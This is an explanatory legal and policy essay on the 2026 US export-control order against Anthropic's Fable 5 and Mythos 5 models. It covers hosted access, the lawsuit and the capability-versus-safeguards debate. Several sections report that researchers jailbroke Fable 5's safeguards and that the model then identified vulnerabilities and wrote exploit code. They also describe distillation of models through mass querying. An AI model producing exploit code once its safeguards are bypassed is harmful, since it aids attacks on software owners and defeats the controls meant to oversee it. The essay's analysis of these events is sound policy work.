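# Restricting exports of frontier AI models: exceptional capability or inadequate safeguards

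## What an export control on an AI model restricts

An export control is a rule requiring government permission before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The United States has long applied such rules to goods and software with military uses, including encryption programs and advanced computer chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

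A government might restrict a model either because of what it can do (the capability criterion) or because its protections against misuse are inadequate (the safeguard criterion). The difference matters to other developers because they can respond to a complaint about weak protections by strengthening them, but can respond to one about capability only by offering a weaker model or choosing their customers.

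A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anthropic and OpenAI instead keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers or a cloud company's and sell hosted access. The model runs on those servers, and customers send it requests over the internet and receive its answers without ever receiving the weights.

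Hosting also lets the developer put safeguards between the model and the customer to keep people from misusing the model's dangerous abilities. Developers vet customers, monitor what they do, and train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful.

### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the executive branch to regulate the export of sensitive items, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses.

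An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." It usually is, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are, with a few exclusions. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another provision requires one. One exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, removes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once a developer has published it, which makes an open-weight model hard to bring under these rules after its weights are released.

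A license requirement can come from the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive item an Export Control Classification Number. The exporter looks up whether that number needs a license for the destination. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99. BIS can also use a holding series, 0Y521, to control items temporarily while it decides where they belong. The list currently has no entry for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one, 4E091, but BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

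A license requirement can also depend on what the buyer will do with the item or who the buyer is. These end-use and end-user controls, in Part 744 of the EAR, can apply to an item that is not on any list. Section 744.22, for example, lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern such as China and Russia. The 2018 Act separately allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

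BIS can use these powers without writing a public rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, with no advance notice or public comment. Commerce does not publish the letters, and it has used them fairly regularly against sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters have typically concerned particular foreign buyers and have often preceded broader public restrictions. The chip designer Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Anthropic letter was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

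An export control applies only when somebody exports something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" in two ways that matter here. The first is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The second is the deemed export, the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's country. For example, if a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an engineer on its staff who is an Indian citizen working on a visa, the company has exported the design to India. The rule would not apply if the engineer were a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

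### Weights, outputs and use

Rozenshtein distinguishes between export controls on an AI model's weights, on particular dangerous outputs, and on any use of the running model. Most of the practical consequences depend on which of these a control covers.

Export law fits the weights most easily, because a foreign laboratory or intelligence service would need them to run the model on its own. A company that sent them to a server in another country would be exporting in the ordinary sense. But if the weights stay on American servers, a control on them affects the developer's own staff rather than its customers, domestic or foreign. Engineers who work directly with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents would need a license to keep doing their jobs. Rozenshtein points out that some of these engineers may be the people who would fix the flaw that worried the government. He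 argues that, over time, the rule would also make it hard for American companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine executes. Weights are no more readable than object code. If a court classed them as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would not be a deemed export, though sending them to London would still be an export. BIS instead treated weights as technology in its short-lived list entry, 4E091, where the "E" marks the list's technology group. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

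A control on outputs would instead apply to particular answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. It would affect foreign users who would otherwise get those answers, but not a French novelist using the same model to check her grammar. The developer could comply by using classifiers and refusal training to stop the model from giving those answers to foreign users.

If the control attaches to any use of the running model, it covers every foreign customer abroad, every foreign national using the model inside the United States, and the developer's foreign staff. It also affects American companies with mixed workforces, which would have to bar some employees from using the model. If the developer cannot tell its users apart by nationality, the control in effect covers everyone. Anthropic could not distinguish them, so it switched both models off worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce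 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that, read broadly, the letter's reasoning would extend to any company selling AI services over the internet to foreign persons. The letter could also be read more narrowly, to mean that BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive outputs.

### Is hosted access an export?

Whether Commerce may control the use of a model depends on whether a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. For most of the past two decades, BIS's position was that remote use of ordinary software is not an export. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a company could host software on an American server and let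 foreigners use it without exporting anything, so long as the users could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Offering the same program for download abroad was an export. Under this position, an ordinary customer of a hosted AI model does not receive an export. Advisory opinions are only BIS's own reading, which it can change, but Mayer Brown found the relevant opinions still posted on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, after the letter had gone out.

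For foreign nationals inside the United States, the argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code in speech or writing. A customer of a hosted model does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

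When BIS adopted this definition in 2016, it added an explanation that critics of the Anthropic order now cite. Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* reproduces the passage, in which BIS reasoned that a foreign person with only "theoretical or potential access" to technology has not yet been shown anything, so no release has happened. This fits hosted models less neatly than the critics suggest, since it most naturally describes someone who could open a file but has not. A hosted model's customer does use the model, but has no access to its weights, even potentially. BIS's reasoning still helps the customer, because the test is whether anything controlled has been revealed, and using a model does not ordinarily reveal how it was built.

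Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, in which a laboratory sends another laboratory's model an enormous number of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar replies. The rival never obtains the original weights, but its model may gain much of the original's capability. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' capabilities this way. Commerce would argue that if enough access to a model amounts to a copy of it, then access is a release.

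The essay answers that the EAR already treat a similar case, object code, the other way. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The essay reasons that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not count there, it should not count for a chatbot. This is persuasive up to a point, but the exclusion for object code applies only inside the country, and a company that sends object code abroad does export it. The analogy therefore helps a foreign engineer in Boston more than a customer in Toronto, whose better argument is that she receives no code.

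The risk of distillation, in which developers train their own model on another model's outputs, is a reason to control bulk querying or to cut off particular laboratories. It does not justify a general ban, because most foreign users are not training models.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, based on the model's outputs. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and controlled items include certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build or operate such a tool might therefore itself be controlled technology. The user plainly receives the answer, so there is no question about whether it has been released. On this view, the answer is like technical advice that a consultant emails to a foreign client, which export law can clearly cover.

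This theory also has limits. It requires identifying which controlled items the answers would help to develop or use, and a Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce named none and placed its requirement on the models themselves. The essay adds that users have, at most, potential access to answers the model has not yet written. An answer that only repeats published material would seem to fall outside the EAR, as the material itself does. The theory suits a narrow control on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all use.

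To get from one to the other, Rozenshtein says, the government would have to justify the ban as a precaution, on the ground that the developer's existing protections do not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Which of the two criteria matters more depends on what is being controlled. If the control covers the model's output, safeguards are central, because a model that could write a cyberweapon sends no controlled technology to anyone if its classifiers reliably block the attempt. If the control covers the model itself, because its weights are valuable or rivals can distill it, capability matters more. Good classifiers against cyberattacks are then largely irrelevant, since a laboratory can distill a model's skill at ordinary programming without ever asking a forbidden question.

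Developers of hosted models might argue that the exclusion for published software covers them, and Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible for Anthropic because so many people could use its models. The argument fits poorly with the rest of the case against the order, because the strongest objection to calling access an export is that users never receive the software. If they never receive it, it is hard to see how the developer has published it.

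Other American law does reach hosted services. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia extend to certain cloud-based services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings in property as well as exports. The Act has drawbacks for restricting AI models, though, because an amendment to it bars controls on "informational materials", which a model's answers arguably are, and Treasury has no direct counterpart to the "is informed" letter.

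The case for stretching export law is mainly practical. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that what crosses the border in hosted AI is "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and that the most important risks come from use. An intelligence service that wants to find flaws in a power company's software may not care much whether it owns the model that finds them. That is a serious reason to want authority over access, but it does not show that the EAR already confer it. On the regulations as they stand, the critics have the stronger argument, at least where a control covers all use rather than particular outputs.

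In November 2026 BIS regulated one kind of remote access by public rule. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. The export is still the sale of a physical chip, and the remote customer matters only as part of the chip's end use, so BIS did not have to declare that renting a computer is an export. Wiley Rein judges that the rule materially narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the subject as chips and servers, and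 the rule leaves the status of a hosted model about where it was.

### The lawsuit and the bill

A court nearly had to decide this question. On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and that a model and its answers are informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had also signaled it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

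Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after the filing. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, noted on July 31 in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore sets no precedent on whether access is an export. The episode suggests that such a precedent may be hard to get, since a letter that takes effect in hours and is withdrawn within weeks gives a court little time to rule.

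A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle much of the matter by amending the 2018 Act to cover remote access. The summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025.

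As far as the public record shows, the bill has stayed in committee since. In early December 2026, Senator Jim Banks said the annual defense bill contained export-control legislation from McCormick and others, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant this bill.

Critics of the Anthropic order cite the bill as evidence against Commerce, arguing that the House would not have voted to grant a power the department already had. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs more authority. The inference has some force, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of Senate sponsor Dave McCormick, states only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

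The bill's sponsors describe it as extending existing controls on technology to people who use that technology remotely, so its passage would not by itself put any particular model under control. Because the entry for model weights is no longer on the control list, Commerce would still have to bring a model under control through a new entry, an end-use rule or another letter, and decide on what grounds to do so.

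## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions called Project Glasswing. It warned that wider distribution was too risky because the model could find security flaws in software (Fortune, 2026). Members of the group used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

On June 9 Anthropic released two products built on the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with restrictions on sensitive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that without these safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". The two products differ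 only in their safeguards and customers, so how Commerce treated each is evidence of what worried it.

The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had also approved the deployment. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions only the testing.

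### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday, June 11. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Jassy was responding to a request from the administration for feedback. By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles were meeting about it.

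Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of that Friday. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the hours of discussion included little information about the threat. Neither establishes how much Anthropic knew about the threat when it declined.

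The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users, including Americans, had lost access to Fable 5, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this result and used export controls knowing that Anthropic would have to block everyone to comply. The earlier phone calls support that reading, because officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and nobody involved has described a request to screen out foreigners.

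### The letters and their legal grounds

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of June 12, and reporters soon obtained copies. He told Anthropic to apply for an individually validated license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic could apply through BIS's usual licensing website and that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply.

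Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the order. Bloomberg wrote that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which saw the same letter, wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The reports probably differ because Lutnick stated a legal conclusion without the facts behind it. One of the two provisions he cited was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule, and a letter relying on that rule has to assert such a risk. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Anthropic also complained that he gave no specific details of the government's concern.

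Section 744.22 is a poor fit for an order covering every foreign national. It applies only to certain countries, while the order also covered a hospital in Toronto and an Anthropic engineer with a British passport. Commerce has a partial answer in diversion, which happens when an item sold to an acceptable buyer ends up with an unacceptable one. An intelligence agency in Beijing can use an account opened in Singapore, so a license requirement limited to Chinese customers would be easy to get around. That argument supports strict checks on customers everywhere, but it is a much weaker reason to bar Anthropic's own staff, whom the company has already identified and hired. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using Section 744.22 to impose a worldwide requirement that applies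 regardless of use.

Lutnick also relied on 50 USC 4817(b)(1), the 2018 Act's power over emerging technology. This power fits the order's breadth better because it is not tied to particular countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Its use also raised a dispute over procedure. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

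These citations are weaker evidence of the government's motive than they look. The emerging-technology power depends on a technology's importance, which resembles the capability criterion. The military-intelligence rule depends on where an item may end up, a concern that could arise from either a model's abilities or the ease of misusing it. Neither provision was written to address jailbreaks, so an official worried mainly about a jailbreak would have had to describe the problem as a dangerous technology or a risk of diversion.

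Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick sent his second letter, dated June 26, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to the organizations he listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees.

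The list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick kept the right to revise the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Axios also reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns.

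On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his public post, in which he referred to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In the letter itself, which Reuters saw, he tied the decision to three commitments from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists them:

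- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fable 5 went back online worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 was available to the approved American organizations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other domestic and foreign partners.

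### What each side said

The fullest public defense of the order came from David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI and by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarizes his June 13 post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order but wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

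Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This concern differs from Sacks's, which was about Fable 5's safeguards. A remedy for one, such as a new classifier or a few weeks' delay, would not in itself resolve the other.

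*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access. That threat came before the release of Fable 5, so it cannot have been a response to the Amazon report. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not brought up Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China.

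A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company, saying its "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust. This complaint is about how Anthropic behaved after officials raised the problem, so it could apply to the developer of any model, however capable.

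Anthropic responded within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior. The company argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that a narrow one justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

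More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter on June 14. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico reported that officials were "unmoved by Amodei's arguments" and felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof".

Much of this argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's dangerous abilities or only to a routine task that Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution. Anthropic's answer is the more specific of the two. It tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and said that weaker ones could reproduce the results. But this is the company's account of its own product, and it changed slightly over the eighteen days. On June 12 Anthropic described only the discovery of minor flaws, while on June 30 it added that Fable 5 had once written code demonstrating an exploit. The addition makes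 the officials' alarm easier to understand, but it does not prove Sacks right, since Anthropic says every model it tried could write the same code.

### Testing the two criteria against the case

The timing of the order fits the safeguard criterion. The underlying model had the same abilities on June 12 as on June 9, when the government let the release go ahead. Between those dates, officials learned that Amazon's researchers could get past the model's safeguards. They then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Asking for a fix makes little sense if they thought the model was too capable to release to the public with any safeguards.

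Fable 5's return supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Commerce let the whole world use the model again. The company described no reduction in the underlying model's capabilities, so if capability alone had been the problem, it would still have been there on July 1. In the reported passages of his letters, Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress and commitments and did not mention any change in the government's own defenses. The dates do allow another explanation, that the government had used the interval to strengthen those defenses, as the official quoted by Axios had wanted.

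The model's capability is still needed to explain why this jailbreak led to an export control. Narrow jailbreaks are common, and Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, yet the government had never before restricted access to a model in this way. Officials took this one seriously because of the capabilities they believed the safeguards were restricting. Sacks linked the jailbreak to capability when he compared Mythos to a cyberweapon. The emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited also fits a concern about the model's abilities.

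The inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't directly affect Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards from the start and relied mainly on Anthropic's choice of customers. Capability is a simple explanation, since Mythos 5 gives its users more direct access to the same underlying model. But Mythos 5 had the same abilities on June 9, and selected partners had had access to an earlier Mythos model since April without a license requirement.

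The suspicion of Chinese access might explain how the safeguard criterion covers Mythos as well as Fable 5. Customer vetting is a safeguard, and it failed if a China-linked group obtained Mythos. The order would then rest on a classifier failure in Fable 5 and a vetting failure in Mythos. But the evidence for the vetting failure comes from the White House and an anonymous source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. A simpler possibility is that Commerce named both products because they contain the same model and the department had only hours to write the letter.

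Mythos 5 also became available again first, five days before Fable 5. If Commerce had ranked the products by what a user could do with them, Mythos 5 should have returned last. The sequence makes more sense as a judgment about users. About a hundred known American organizations present a small risk of diversion even with a very capable model, while Fable 5 is open to anyone and depends on its classifiers. This fits both a safeguard criterion that counts customer vetting and a capability criterion that lets only approved customers have the strongest models.

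Mythos 5 had also been limited to vetted partners before the order, but Anthropic had chosen them for the June release. When the model returned on June 26, Lutnick approved the list and kept the power to change it, which gave the government control over who could use the model. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, notes in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that all the organizations on the list were American. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting after June 30, even though a license was no longer required. A limit on who may use a very capable model therefore seems to have outlasted the export control on Mythos 5, by informal agreement.

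Other parts of the case fit neither criterion well. Foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff could reach the company's technology without a jailbreak, so weak safeguards against jailbreaks were not a reason to restrict them. A concern about exceptional capability would not explain why Commerce restored their access to Mythos 5 after two weeks but left the Fable 5 restriction in place. The commitment to cooperate on future models could not make the existing models less capable or better protected, but it does address the complaint about lost trust.

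The best explanation is that the models' cyber abilities made officials willing to use export controls, the reported jailbreak prompted them to act, and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 turned a request into an order. The order then ended because Anthropic repaired the safeguard and promised to cooperate. This explanation deserves only moderate confidence because it is inferred from press accounts and from letters that give conclusions without evidence. The role of safeguards is better supported for Fable 5, where both the trigger and the remedy involved them, than for Mythos 5. For other developers, how they respond to a government request may matter as much as anything they can measure in their models.

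### The dispute with the Pentagon

The administration had another possible reason to act against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Defense Department declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic went to court. In early June, days before the export order, department head Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the designation, according to Fortune (2026).

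Transformer concluded that this history made it hard to tell whether the administration issued the order out of concern for safety or to crush a company it disliked. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a wider suspicion that senior officials were picking favorites for personal and political reasons. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "baffling". Ball observed that the same government had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China but was now cutting off allies who relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

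Some facts support the suspicion. The order named only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says other companies' models could produce the same results. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks had repeatedly clashed with the company and accused it of using fear of AI to win regulation in its own favor. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them, which suggests that the dispute was about more than a technical flaw.

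Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. His denial alone is weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. The warning came from Amazon, an investor that stood to lose money from Anthropic's troubles. Officials first sought a voluntary withdrawal. If the person who spoke to Reuters is right, the government had approved Fable 5 a few days earlier, when obstructing the launch would have been much less disruptive. It also ended the order after eighteen days. A government set on punishing Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 offline longer while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were meanwhile helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, which shows at least that the government was not uniformly hostile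 to the company.

The export order also had a stronger legal basis than the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Lawfare called the label "legally dubious" but found "a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. That makes the order less obviously a pretext, though the agency could still have used a plausible power for a bad reason.

The most useful comparison is with OpenAI. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, so the government's concern about powerful models extended beyond one disfavored company. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI received its request after the industry had seen what happened when Anthropic declined one. Officials may also have wanted to look even-handed by then.

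The government's security concern was probably genuine, and a grudge is not needed to explain why it acted. The bad relationship more plausibly explains how it acted, since the government set a short deadline, shared little evidence and issued an order far broader than the flaw that prompted it. Haste could have produced the same order, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

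## Exceptional capability as a reason to restrict

David Sacks defended the June order partly by treating Mythos as a cyberweapon. Governments control weapons exports because of what the weapons can do, no matter how carefully the manufacturer stores them. The capability criterion applies the same reasoning to AI models.

A model meets this criterion if it can perform a specified dangerous task to a specified standard when skilled people try to get its best performance with its safeguards switched off. The task might be breaking into a well-defended company network. The standard would set how often the model must succeed, at what cost and with how much human help. The safeguards must be off because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

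Under this definition, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are equally capable because they share one underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model, while Fable 5 offers no unique offensive abilities because its safeguards are so strong. These descriptions reasonably reflect what a customer gets from each product, but they include the effect of the safeguards, so they cannot settle whether the model itself is too capable to export.

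### Absolute capability, relative capability and marginal uplift

People who call a model exceptionally capable may mean different things. Some may mean absolute capability, which is whether the model can do a dangerous task, regardless of what other models can do. A model that can break into a hardened network in April can still do so in December, even if five competitors can do it too by then.

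A claim of exceptional capability can be relative, meaning that the model can do things no rival's model can. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these models, testified, however, that frontier capabilities "remain on trend", although it also called their performance on cyber tasks extraordinary. A restriction based on this kind of lead is no longer justified once a rival catches up.

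Marginal uplift is how much a model adds to a user's ability to do harm, beyond what already available tools provide. It depends on the user as well as the model, since instructions that greatly help a beginner may be useless to a professional. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes a similar measure, "capability gain". A jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available tools can do the same thing, and high if it can significantly speed up even experts.

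AI can provide uplift by improving existing kinds of attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, and that the attackers exploited old weaknesses. But the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An official who counted only new abilities would have found no uplift, even though organizations in several sectors were reporting break-ins.

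### Criminals and rival states

A criminal gang might use a powerful model to extort a hospital, and a gang in Ohio could do the same damage as one in Minsk. The risk of crime is therefore a reason to vet every customer, at home and abroad, and an export control is a clumsy way to do that. This risk depends mostly on how much the model helps people with modest skills.

A rival state already employs skilled hackers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without changing their goals. A state may also gain from lawful uses, such as designing chips or writing the software to train its own next model. Relative capability matters more here, because a state gains little from buying a model no better than its own.

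This fear fits export control better because the license requirement can vary by destination. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, made the case in *AI and the American Dream* to a Senate committee on June 11, the day before the order. He argued that the United States should let its companies thrive "at home and with trusted partners abroad" while denying strategic technology to adversaries, and he named Mythos as a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyberattacks may become. His reasoning would also cover a model that could not hack anything but gave a rival's scientists a large advantage, so a government that adopts it still needs a way to decide which advantages are large enough to matter.

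### The argument and its three premises

Exceptional capability justifies restricting a model only if the model gives a foreign actor an ability it lacks, the restriction denies that ability for a useful time, and the resulting loss to defenders, allies and industry is smaller than the benefit.

Critics of the June order argued that the models offered foreigners nothing they didn't already have. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed out that GPT-5.5 had performed only slightly worse than Mythos Preview in a British government test. Two Chinese developers had also just released strong open models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. If a comparable model is already available abroad, restricting the American one achieves little.

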